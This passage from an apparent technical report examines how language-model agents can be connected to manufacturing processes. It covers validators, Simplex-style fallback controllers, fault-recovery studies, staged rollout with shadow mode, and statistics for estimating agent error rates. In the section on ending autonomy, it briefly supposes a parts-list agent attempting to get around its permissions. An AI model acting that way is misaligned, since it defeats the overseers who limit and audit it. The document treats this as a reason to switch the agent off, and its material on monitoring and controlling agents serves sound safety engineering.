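If engineers know the function *β*, they can treat the model's errors much like any other disturbance and calculate how far the plant might drift. But *β* is hard to find. Nobody can tell from a model's design how often it will request 800 °C when 80 °C is right, and estimating a very small probability from trials is again limited by the 3/*n* rule. A conventional program can cap the size of the error by refusing any value outside a permitted range, but a wrong value within the range still gets through. Du and Chan call their result a design template and say the lack of formal stability proofs is the field's central open problem.

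A stronger objection is that factories already rely on learned vision. Edwards and colleagues note that electronics manufacturers use automated optical inspection to check circuit boards. When a neural network gives a wrong verdict, an engineer usually can't trace it to a line of code. But learned vision is easier to accept in inspection than in a safety function. A network with a fixed structure does about the same amount of calculation for every image, so it can have a known maximum time when it runs on its own computer. Its error rate is also measurable. To show that it misses fewer than 1 defect in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 defective samples without a miss. At one image a second, the test takes a little over eight hours, though collecting the images may take far longer. A missed defect also usually leads to a lost board rather than an injured worker.

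Huang and colleagues want to use learned vision for safety itself. In their prototype, a language model helps engineers turn a safety standard into the distance condition given earlier, but it plays no part once the robot is running. During operation, a vision network locates people, and a fixed rule slows or stops the robot. Two computers run in parallel so that one can keep protecting people if the other fails. The team aims for performance level d but has not obtained certification.

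This design deals with timing better than with perception. Measuring the network's worst-case execution time shows that its output will arrive soon enough, but the network may still fail to detect someone. If both computers use the same trained network, they could both miss a person crouching behind a pallet. The prototype shows that learned software need not be slow or unpredictable in its timing, but the team would still need evidence that it very rarely misses people.

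Avoiding learned systems is not necessarily the safer choice. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary distance sensors can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous movement. These sensors can therefore stop a machine unnecessarily or miss a hazard. A camera that recognises someone falling towards a robot might prevent an injury that a simpler sensor would not. Adding a learned system that can only stop the robot, while keeping the conventional protection, would provide some of this benefit.

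A manufacturer can choose between deterministic software and AI separately for each task. It can use an agent to investigate why a press keeps stopping and still leave the stop function in a safety controller. An engineer at a defence robotics company told Edwards and colleagues that firms can "stay deterministic and be a 1997 company" or learn to use AI. This worry about falling behind is reasonable if a firm demands a traceable line of code from every program it buys, because it would reject useful tools for searching documents or checking drawings.

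The technical obstacles may also shrink. Repeatable inference already exists, though it is slower. A small model on its own computer, with a strict limit on the length of its answers, could well have a known maximum response time. Du and Chan say that keeping language models out of the fast loop reflects what engineers can prove today and is not a fundamental limit. Proving that the answers are right often enough will probably remain the hardest part, because faster hardware does not provide that proof.

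### Where the requirement applies

The case for deterministic control depends on the function, and in particular on how quickly the machine acts and what happens if the output is wrong:

| Function | What it needs | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions, such as guard interlocks and emergency stops | Repeatability, bounded time, traceability and evidence of a very low failure rate | Nothing while the machine runs; it can draft tests and documents for engineers to review |
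| Motion and sequence control | Repeatability and bounded time | Write code that engineers test before loading it |
| Setpoints for slow processes | Safe limits and a safe response if no answer arrives | Propose a value |
| Inspection of parts | A measured error rate and an answer before the part moves on | Investigate patterns in the defects found by a separate vision system |
| Diagnosis, maintenance planning and scheduling | A result that people can check before acting | Do the work within fixed permissions |

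Agents can still write control programs because the requirement for deterministic behaviour applies to the program in the controller, not to how it was written. An agent may produce three different programs from the same request. Once engineers have chosen, tested and loaded one, the PLC runs that fixed program on every cycle. The agent's variation adds some review time but does not affect how the conveyor runs.

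AI agents can also support work around the machine, such as the coordination of technicians and spare parts that TechTarget describes. A delay of several seconds does no harm there, and a person can reject a poor suggestion.

Setpoints are the difficult case because a temperature that is safe for the equipment can still be wrong for the product. An agent that sets the temperature of a heating process doesn't have to meet the demands placed on a PLC, since the process may give it plenty of time and software can keep every request within safe limits. But it could still ruin the batch by choosing 82 °C instead of 78 °C, even if it answers on time and leaves a complete log.

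## Connecting an agent to a running process

An agent that picks 82 °C instead of 78 °C can ruin a batch only if that setting reaches the heater. The firm decides whether an operator types in the value, a program checks it and passes it on, or the agent switches the heater directly.

### From advice to direct control

The table orders the possible connections by how directly the model affects the machine. It assumes that the plant keeps its interlocks and any separate safety controller, and that the agent cannot change them.

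| What the agent does | What still protects the process | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data and advises | Everything that protected it before | An operator follows bad advice |
| Proposes a setpoint that a person approves | The existing controller, the interlocks and the operator's judgement | The operator approves out of habit, or after conditions have changed |
| Proposes a setpoint that a fixed program validates | The existing controller, the interlocks and the programmed limits | A permitted value is wrong for the product, or several permitted values add up to harm |
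| Tunes a conventional controller | The interlocks and the controller's fixed response time | New settings make the process oscillate or recover too slowly |
| Commands actuators itself | Only the interlocks and safety controller | A late, missing or wrong command affects the machine at once |

Du and Chan use a similar order in their survey. A model that only interprets data for a controller is the easiest to certify. Next is a model that sets targets, limits or controller settings while a proven controller keeps the process stable. A model that issues control actions itself has the weakest guarantees.

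They do not distinguish approval by a person from approval by a program, but the two fail in different ways. An operator may notice a smell or noise that no sensor reports, but may also approve the 500th request with little thought. A program checks every request the same way, but only against the limits someone gave it.

Any model that sends values to a controller works from old readings. If it takes 30 seconds to answer, those readings are 30 seconds old by the time the controller gets the value. When a call to the model fails, the controller in Du and Chan's scheme keeps the last value it received. That is harmless if the value was a steady 70 °C, but not if it was a short boost that the agent meant to cancel. Each value should therefore have an expiry time, after which the controller returns to a normal setting.

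Tuning changes how strongly a controller reacts to error, whereas a new setpoint changes its target. Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which calculate their output from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Tuning adjusts three numbers, called gains, that determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. A bad gain may go unnoticed until the next disturbance, when the controller overreacts. Switching quickly between two sets of gains can make a process unstable even when each set is stable on its own. Du and Chan report that researchers have hardly analysed such switching by language models.

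*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) shows that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, once trained for the task, can often recommend good PID gains at the first attempt. However, the benchmark left out actuator limits, measurement noise and real-time delays. The paper advises firms to keep testing the recommended gains before using them.

Some researchers go further and let models issue commands while the process runs. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents respond to events on a production system and send commands to its automation modules. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) uses a small model, partly to avoid the variable delay of cloud services, and a validator that checks the model's proposed moves before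 they reach the process. Du and Chan also cite a study in which GPT-4o controlled the climate of a real greenhouse. They see direct control mainly as a way to test how well a model performs unaided, and consider it suitable at most for slow processes.

### A validator for one temperature

Suppose the temperature setpoint of a heated vessel must stay between 60 °C and 80 °C and may change by at most 2 °C a minute. A validator is a fixed program between the agent and the temperature controller. It could follow these rules:

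```
IF Request < 60 OR Request > 80 THEN
    refuse the request and keep the present setpoint
ELSE
    RampMinutes := ABS(Request - Setpoint) / 2
    move the setpoint evenly over at least RampMinutes
```

The setpoint is 70 °C and the agent requests 78 °C. The request is within the range, and at the maximum rate of 2 °C per minute, the 8 °C change must take at least 4 minutes. The validator accepts the request and raises the setpoint in small steps, reaching 72, 74, 76 and 78 °C at one-minute intervals. If the agent requests 85 °C, the validator refuses, leaves the setpoint at 70 °C and returns the reason.

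The agent may also request a new target during a ramp. If it requests 66 °C after two minutes, when the setpoint has reached 74 °C, the ramp down must take at least four minutes. A validator that calculated from the starting value of 70 °C would allow a two-minute ramp, at twice the permitted rate.

The validator could reduce 85 °C to 80 °C instead of refusing it. Du and Chan describe safety filters that work like this, changing each command as little as possible to keep the system in a safe region. This suits a moving robot, which cannot wait for a better command, but refusal is usually better for a slow heating process. An agent that asks for 85 °C has probably misunderstood something, and reducing the value would run the process at a temperature nobody chose for the product.

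Limiting the setpoint does not strictly limit the temperature. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested the ordinary controllers of a simulated chemical plant and found that the process overshot a new setpoint by up to 20% of the change. A 20% overshoot after a sudden step from 70 °C to 80 °C would take the vessel to 82 °C. Ramping the setpoint reduces the overshoot but may not remove it, so the highest permitted setpoint should leave a margin below the temperature that does damage.

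### Allowed requests that add up to harm

Now suppose the product spoils if it spends more than 30 minutes of a batch above 75 °C. The agent makes four requests, and the validator accepts them all because each is within the range and no ramp exceeds 2 °C a minute. For simplicity, the product's temperature follows the setpoint exactly.

| Minute | Request | Ramp | Effect | Total time above 75 °C by the end of the ramp |
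|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 °C | 4 min | Rises past 75 °C at minute 2.5 | 1.5 min |
| 20 | 74 °C | 2 min | Falls past 75 °C at minute 21.5 | 19 min |
| 30 | 78 °C | 2 min | Rises past 75 °C at minute 30.5 | 20.5 min |
| 50 | 72 °C | 3 min | Falls past 75 °C at minute 51.5 | 40 min |

The batch spoils at minute 41.5, although no request broke a rule. To prevent this, the validator has to track the total time the batch has spent above 75 °C. It should calculate this from the measured temperature, because the agent's report may be wrong. At minute 30, only 11 minutes remain. The validator can refuse the third request, or accept it on condition that the setpoint starts to fall by minute 40, since the fall from 78 °C to 75 °C takes another minute and a half.

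A process can also drift from its specification through successive small changes. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports this in a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set new purity targets every five minutes. Before each change, a validator simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits.

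At one operating point, the flow into the column rose by 20% and the purity began to drift. In 6 of 10 runs without the validator, the model replaced the specified purity target with the drifted value. When Rosenthal added the validator, it allowed the early changes because each was safe for the next 30 minutes, and it intervened only when the column approached a limit. The validator still cut the median accumulated error by about 92%.

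However, the column did not recover. After rejecting a target, the validator went back to the last one it had accepted, which had already drifted. When the model finally tried to return to the specification, the validator rejected the change because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. Limiting how far each target could be from the original specification would probably have caught the drift earlier. Rosenthal also found that clearer instructions to the model prevented the drift in all ten runs.

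The same validator blocked correct operation because the specified purity was exactly on a safety limit, so the slightest excess counted as a violation. At one operating point, the validator rejected the specification itself and ended all 50 runs in their first cycle. Of its 590 interventions in the main test, 534 came from this lack of margin. A temperature validator would have the same problem if the recipe called for 80 °C and the validator refused any request predicted to exceed 80 °C.

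Rosenthal also compared the agent with model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate the best next moves. When the column had to reach its specification from an unusual operating point, the agent without the validator had about a third of MPC's error. When the column was already at its specification and the flow or composition of the incoming liquid changed, the agent had about ten times MPC's error. An agent may therefore help choose new targets after a large change, but this experiment gives no reason to use one for routine regulation. Rosenthal tested only one simulated column, although a second language model also did worse than MPC on routine disturbances.

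### A simple controller that can take over

Rosenthal places the validator in the tradition of the Simplex architecture. Engineers developed Simplex in the 1990s so that they could use complex control software without first proving it correct. It has three parts:

- A complex controller normally runs the process because it performs better.
- A simple controller, which engineers have tested thoroughly, can bring the process to a safe condition.
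- A switching program watches the process and gives control to the simple controller before a safe recovery becomes impossible.

The switching program has to act early enough. Suppose the contents of the vessel start to decompose at 85 °C. With the heater fully on, the temperature rises by at most 2 °C a minute, and the program checks it every half minute. After the heater goes off, heat stored in the vessel's walls can raise the temperature by another 3 °C. The simple controller must then take over at

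85 − (2 × 0.5) − 3 = 81 °C

An early switch can take control from the agent even when the validator has allowed its request. With these invented numbers, an overshoot to 82 °C would trigger a takeover after an allowed request for 80 °C. Engineers could lower the highest permitted setpoint or use a gentler ramp. They should also decide when the agent gets control back, because an automatic return could repeat the same mistake.

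The fallback in the distillation column went wrong because it used the last accepted target, which depended on the model's earlier choices. An error in those choices therefore carried over into the fallback. A Simplex design would switch to a controller and a target that engineers had tested beforehand, and would do so while the column could still return to the specification.

The guarantee covers only the dangers engineers considered when they set the switching point. A controller that turns the heater off at 81 °C prevents decomposition, but the batch may still spoil if it stays above 75 °C for too long. The architecture also relies on accurate sensors and working equipment. If the heater's relay sticks, the simple controller cannot turn the heater off either.

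### Fault recovery, step by step

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, combine a validator with a fallback to handle faults such as a failing pump. In one of their examples, deposits build up on the cooling surface of a chemical reactor, and the reactor gets too hot even with the cooling valve almost fully open. The system responds in these steps:

1. **Detection.** A conventional statistical program compares the readings with normal operation and identifies the fault.
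2. **Retrieval.** Software queries a database of plant relations, such as which valve supplies which vessel, which changes of operating state are possible and which limits apply. It adds the relevant part to the model's prompt.
3. **Planning.** The language model chooses an operating state that the plant can reach despite the fault.
4. **Action synthesis.** A further call to the model turns the plan into commands. For the reactor, these are setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow.
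5. **Simulation.** A program runs the commands on a mathematical model of the plant with the same fault.
6. **Validation.** Fixed rules check the simulated result against the interlocks and operating limits, the time allowed for recovery, and how fast valves and pumps can move.
7. **Re-prompting.** If a check fails, the software tells the model which one and asks for another proposal.
8. **Fallback.** If the model produces no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

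To compensate for the fouled cooling surface, the system reduced the inflow, so the reactor produced less heat and less product. In the published example, the temperature had passed its normal safety threshold before the system did this, so on a real reactor an interlock might have acted first.

Both test plants were simulated in Python. One copied a laboratory installation at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth, and the other represented a stirred reactor. Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with two small OpenAI models.

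| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing | Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing | Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
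| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the mixing plant, the paper gives totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which apparently include ten fault-free runs for each model. For the reactor, a run that ended in the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant stayed safe. The success rates therefore measure how often the language model solved the problem rather than how often the plant was in danger.

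One call to a model took 2 to 3.5 seconds, but a complete run averaged 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the model and the plant. Searching the database, simulating the result and repeating rejected steps took most of that time. Vyas and colleagues consider this fast enough for batch processes and for supervising slow ones, but too slow for those with strict real-time limits.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but when the pump was weakened, 71 of the 184 items it switched on should have stayed off. It typically added the main pump even though the plan was to avoid it. A stricter validator could prevent this by allowing only the equipment listed for the chosen state. When the sensor was faulty, the model chose to bypass equipment that still worked.

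Re-prompting corrected slips better than misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run and always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first proposal failed, even with up to five more attempts. Both are small, older models, so current models might fail less often.

The design also had an easier task than an operator has. The detection program identified the fault for the model, and the simulation already included that fault. A simulation cannot test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled, and a bad response may pass the test if the simulation differs from the real plant. Someone also has to build the database of plant relations, often from drawings and documents that software cannot easily read.

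### How much the validator contributes

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several validators on a larger simulated plant, which makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 safety functions that the agent can't bypass. The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults, using four language models.

Without an agent, the safety functions or a failed calculation stopped the plant in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The versions with a validator reduced this to five to eight stops with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Based on invented plant economics, they recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of an estimated $399,000 loss.

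The type of validator mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Check on Llama's proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only whether the plant can carry out the command | 13 |
| A language model acting as judge | 15 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, permissions, procedures and limits | 7 |

The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the judge did harm, but it is no evidence that the judge helped. Fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops. A plant that relies on a small local model would therefore probably gain more from writing good rules than from adding a second model to check the first.

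No validator could have prevented every stop. In four scenarios, the column lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions the researchers tested would have kept it running. Five stops may therefore be close to the best possible result for an agent that takes one action at a time.

The conditions were favourable in three ways. The simulated plant paused while the agent was deciding, so delays could not cause damage. The validator that used simulation had an exact model of the plant. The safety functions read the true temperatures and pressures, even when the ordinary sensors were wrong. On a real plant, the process keeps running while the agent decides, the model is inexact, and a safety sensor can fail.

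### Retuning a roll-to-roll line

A roll-to-roll line unwinds a long sheet of film or paper, prints or coats it, and winds it up again. Motors along the line must keep the sheet at the right tension so that it doesn't wrinkle or tear. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models to choose and tune the motor controller. A conventional controller still calculates every motor command, so the delay and variation of a language model do not enter the fast control loop.

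The framework starts by fitting a simulation to records from the line. An agent then tunes three types of controller in the simulation and selects the best one. In the tests, the best controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which uses a fixed formula to calculate motor commands from the measured tensions and speeds.

Once the controller is running on the line, another agent compares the results with the simulation and proposes new gains. Every proposal has to pass a safety filter, which runs it in the simulation and checks three conditions:

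- The motor commands stay within their limits and do not change too fast.
- The new gains perform better than the present ones.
- The largest error stays acceptable when the properties of the line differ somewhat from those in the simulation.

After tuning, a monitoring agent looks for declining performance and tries to distinguish a control problem from a worn part. The framework updates the simulation when the line stops for scheduled breaks.

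All the published results come from simulation. The abstract mentions validation on a laboratory-scale line, but the paper's validation section describes a simulation study, and its conclusion lists tests on physical equipment as future work. The "real" line was a second simulation with different properties. For example, its roller friction was 15 units, while the simulation used for checking had it set to 10.

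The table gives the typical tension error (root mean square) in newtons. In one test, the target tension of one section jumped from 20 to 44 newtons. In the other, the sheet suddenly moved ten times as fast.

| Controller | Tension change | Speed change |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| After one retuning | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| After two | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| After three | – | 0.29 |
| MPC, for comparison | 1.62 | 1.01 |

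The errors fell by 56% and 82%, and the final versions beat MPC. But Li and colleagues don't describe retuning the MPC controller in the same way on the "real" line, so part of the advantage may come from the retuning itself. They also chose a low speed for the tension test and acknowledge that faster production would be harder to control.

The first version passed its checks in simulation and then ran with lasting errors of more than 3 newtons in several sections, where the targets were 24 to 40 newtons. Material that passed through a physical line during this stage could be scrap. The filter also tests each improvement on the inaccurate simulation that caused the problem, so it might reject gains that would help the real line or approve gains that look better only in the simulation. A firm could limit the damage by running the first trials at low speed with cheap material and an operator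 ready to restore the old gains.

### Evidence from real plants

There appears to be no published measurement from 2026 of a language-model agent adjusting a manufacturing process during regular production. Companies may run such systems without publishing their results. Du and Chan, who do not claim that their survey is complete, also describe current evaluations of language models in physical systems as "simulation-bound". *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists delay, the work of recording plant knowledge, integration with safety systems and managing model versions as constraints on deployment.

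The closest evidence comes from Joo and Kim's live runs at the Korean air-handling plant, which show that a validator can stop an agent's commands on real equipment. There were too few runs to show how often a harmful command would get through, and an air-handling plant usually reacts more slowly and tolerates more error than a chemical reactor or a printing line.

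## Measuring results and deciding whether to extend the agent's freedom

With so little published evidence from real plants, a firm has to collect its own before it gives an agent more freedom. It can do this in five steps:

1. Measure how long people take to do the task by hand and how often they get it wrong.
2. Run the agent in shadow mode, which means on real work but without using its output.
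3. Release the agent's output to engineers, who review all of it.
4. Move to reviewing a sample, but only where errors are cheap and reversible.
5. Withdraw permissions when the results cross a limit that the firm stated beforehand.

Many agents should stay at the third step. The bill-of-materials agent, which compares two revisions of a parts list, may well be one of them.

### The manual baseline and shadow mode

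Among the builders whom Pan and colleagues surveyed, 26% said their agent had no meaningful baseline. One human-resources agent, for example, replaced a mixture of software and manual work that was hard to compare with a single system. A firm whose engineers already compare parts lists can establish a baseline more easily. For a few weeks, the engineers can note when they start and finish each comparison and which mistakes turn up later.

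The human times used for comparison should come from the people who normally do the job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on AI forecasts, Naam notes that a specialist may finish a software task up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. An agent that is faster than the general programmer could still be slower than the firm's own engineer.

Two engineers can estimate the manual error rate by separately comparing the same 30 revisions and rechecking the files wherever their lists differ. Otherwise, the firm might treat one engineer's list as correct and count her mistakes as the agent's.

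In shadow mode, the engineer compares the revisions as usual while the agent does the same job. She doesn't see its report until she has finished. A program then lists the differences between the two results, and a second engineer decides which was right. The firm can also run the agent on old revisions from its archive, as long as the agent can't open the finished comparisons. This could provide hundreds of cases within days.

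The firm should decide what counts as an error before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to excuse awkward results. In their test of factory simulations, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira fixed the criteria before the runs and held back four of their 18 tasks so they could not tune the method to those four.

Shadow mode adds work to every job, and it can't measure how long an engineer takes to review a report or how many of its errors she overlooks. The firm has to release the output to measure those.

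### Five measures, and why output is not one of them

Once engineers use the reports, with full review, the firm can track five things:

| Measure | What the firm counts |
|---|---|
| Time to an accepted result | Everything from the arrival of the files to acceptance, including waiting, review and rework |
| Errors found at review | Missing, wrong or invented changes that the engineer finds in a report |
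| Errors found later | Errors that get past review, each weighted by the cost of correcting it |
| Discarded drafts | Reports that the engineer abandons to do the comparison by hand |
| Reviewer hours | All time spent checking, including on reports that turn out to be right |

Companies often publish a simpler number, the count of tasks completed. In Global Times' *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* (2026), an executive of the Chinese carmaker Chery reports that its AI platform completes more than 14,000 work tasks a day. "Now we count how much work it has actually done," he said. Counting tasks is better than counting questions, but the total would be the same even if staff had to redo a third of them.

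Completed work can also need a lot of correction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) mentions this problem with agents at OpenAI. In the factory test, counting every simulation model that ran as a success would have included models with silent errors.

An invented example shows how misleading output can be as a measure. As before, a manual comparison takes 40 minutes, instructing the agent takes 5 and reviewing its draft takes 12. The engineer discards 40 of 100 drafts.

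| Per 100 revisions | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons delivered | 100 | 100 |
| Instructing the agent | – | 8.3 hours |
| Reviewing its reports | – | 20 hours |
| Comparing by hand | 66.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Correcting errors found later | 1 hour | 26 hours |
| Total | 67.7 hours | 81 hours |
| Average per accepted comparison | 41 minutes | 49 minutes |

The agent's 100 drafts seemed to have saved almost 12 hours before anyone found the later errors. Rework for one wrong capacitor took 25 hours, which turned the saving into a loss of 13 hours.

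A single costly error is also weak evidence that the agent is worse than people, since an engineer working by hand might have missed the same capacitor in another batch. Errors found at review give a better warning because there are more of them and they appear sooner. Errors found after review can take months to appear. Builders of an insurance agent told Pan and colleagues that their feedback comes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. A manufacturer should therefore wait to judge the results until it has built and tested boards from the reviewed revisions.

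### When to sample and when to stop

Some teams in the same study use a second language model to give each answer a confidence score. Experts check the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample is essential because a wrong answer will get a high score if both models miss the error.

A manufacturer could review only a sample of the revisions that change descriptions but not parts, since a wrong description costs little to fix. The conventional comparison program, not the agent, has to identify which revisions qualify, and any it can't classify should go to full review.

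Sampling also delays the discovery of a problem. Suppose 2% of reports are wrong and the reviewer notices every error in the reports she checks. With full review, she finds the first error after an average of 50 reports. If she checks one report in five, she finds it after an average of 250. At three revisions a week, the wait grows from about 17 weeks to 83, and the firm saves only 29 minutes of review a week, too little to justify the delay. A firm with 60 revisions a week would save almost ten hours a week and still find the first error after about four weeks on average.

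The firm should write down in advance what will end the agent's autonomy. For the parts-list agent, a wrong part number that reaches purchasing could mean an immediate return to full review, and any attempt to get around its permissions could mean switching it off. Less serious errors need a numerical limit, such as three wrong reports in the last 100 reviewed. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has an 8% chance of reaching that limit in a given set of 100, while one with a 4% rate has a 77% chance. A limit of one error would be too sensitive, because an agent with a 1% error rate would reach it 63% of the time.

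An administrator, or software outside the model, should withdraw the agent's freedom. The person responsible needs the authority to do this even on a busy day, when the firm will least want to go back to manual work.

### What 300 correct comparisons establish

By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to safety functions, 300 correct comparisons without an error support an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error weakens this considerably. The engineer now needs the error rate *p* at which a record of no more than one error in *n* comparisons would occur only 5% of the time:

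(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *np* ≈ 4.74, compared with 3 for a record with no errors. The next table lists the results for up to three errors.

| Errors in 300 comparisons | Error rate is probably below | Total comparisons needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 474 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |

After one error, the agent needs another 174 correct comparisons to get back to the 1% limit, which takes more than a year at three a week. The firm can't remove the error from the count just because someone has found the cause. If the firm changes the agent's instructions to fix the problem, it has a different system to test.

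The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 revisions came from 12 customers, each with its own spreadsheet layout. The agent may get all of a customer's revisions right if it understands the layout, or all of them wrong if it misreads a column. The firm therefore has only 12 trials of whether the agent can understand a new customer's layout, which is enough to support only the claim that its error rate on new layouts is below about 22%.

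Rare kinds of change have the same problem. If only 20 of the 300 revisions replaced a part with an equivalent, the record supports only the claim that the error rate for replacements is below about 14%. Replacements may matter most to purchasing, so the firm should select extra examples of them from its archive.

Finally, someone has to establish that the 300 comparisons were correct. If the reviewers notice only 90% of wrong reports, a record with no known errors supports a limit of 1.1% instead of 1%. Errors of a type that reviewers never notice are a larger concern, because reviewing more cases would not reveal them.

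### New evidence after a change

The result applies to one version of the agent doing one kind of work. When either changes, the firm needs new evidence:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any answer may differ | All stored test cases |
| New instructions or tools | Fixing one error may cause another | All stored cases, plus new ones for the error that prompted the change |
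| New customer or supplier format | The agent may misread a column | Full review of reports in that format |
| New product line | The parts and the rules for equivalents may differ | Shadow mode on that line |

A better model can make an agent worse. One team told Pan and colleagues that it keeps older models running alongside new ones because the new ones can break its agent's workflow. The agent's instructions and tests had come to depend on how the earlier model behaved.

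Retesting takes much less work with a stored set of cases that have known answers. Several teams start with a small set, add real examples from users and have experts check the answers. Building one can take months in regulated fields. For the parts-list agent, running 300 cases at ten minutes each would take about two days, and a program could check most of the results against the known answers. The firm should keep some cases away from the people who write the instructions, because a set used for every adjustment gradually becomes a poor test of new work.

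Evaluating the agent on a new report format requires new cases in that format. If the agent handles its first 30 reports in a new customer's format correctly, its error rate for that format is probably below about 10%. That may be enough to keep using the agent, but not to reduce review.

An agent's test results can become outdated even without a new release. Ren and colleagues list weak adaptation to changing conditions among the main obstacles for industrial agents, since equipment wears and processes change. They also describe a future in which agents revise their own memory and decision strategies from experience. Such an agent could gradually come to behave differently from the version that passed the tests. A firm that needs stable evidence should freeze the agent's memory between tests, although the agent would then improve less.

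Public standards cover part of this problem. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes seven guidance standards on subjects such as identity codes, descriptions of an agent's capabilities, and tool use. More than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes at the launch. A code can help a factory trace which agent acted, but it doesn't measure how often that agent is wrong. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) lists reliability testing among the subjects of a forum in Beijing in December. The work on ISO/IEC TS 22440 concerns AI in functional safety, so it is of little use for approving an agent that compares parts lists.

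A firm that buys an agent can ask the vendor for a test record that includes the exact version tested, the number and source of the cases, who chose them, and whether the vendor set the pass criteria before running the tests. The firm should then add its own cases, because the vendor's other customers may use formats that differ from its own.

### Do rising capabilities make the limits too tight?

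Some people would object that this procedure is too slow. At three cases a week, a firm needs almost two years to collect 300, and by then much better models are available. The most commonly cited evidence for this view comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time.

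*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since surprised even people close to the work. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

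Agents are also getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. A firm that last tested an agent in March could be paying engineers to look for errors that newer models rarely make.

The other side argues that such averages reveal little about rare and costly failures. METR's two horizons already show how quickly the task length falls as the required reliability rises. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at the edge of what its tasks could reliably measure. Naam gives the 80% horizon as four hours. If METR's curve passed exactly through 16 hours and four hours, the odds of success on a task of *t* hours would be

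p / (1 − p) = 16 / t

where *p* is the probability of success. Extending the curve to higher reliability gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 96% | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

On this curve, an agent would fail about once in 25 attempts at a 40-minute software task, which is the same length as the manual parts-list comparison. The last two rows are especially doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A short task is therefore not necessarily safe, and the simple curve is a poor guide in the range where high reliability matters.

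These tasks also mostly involve software, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results, published in November 2026, as evidence of rapid progress that is becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

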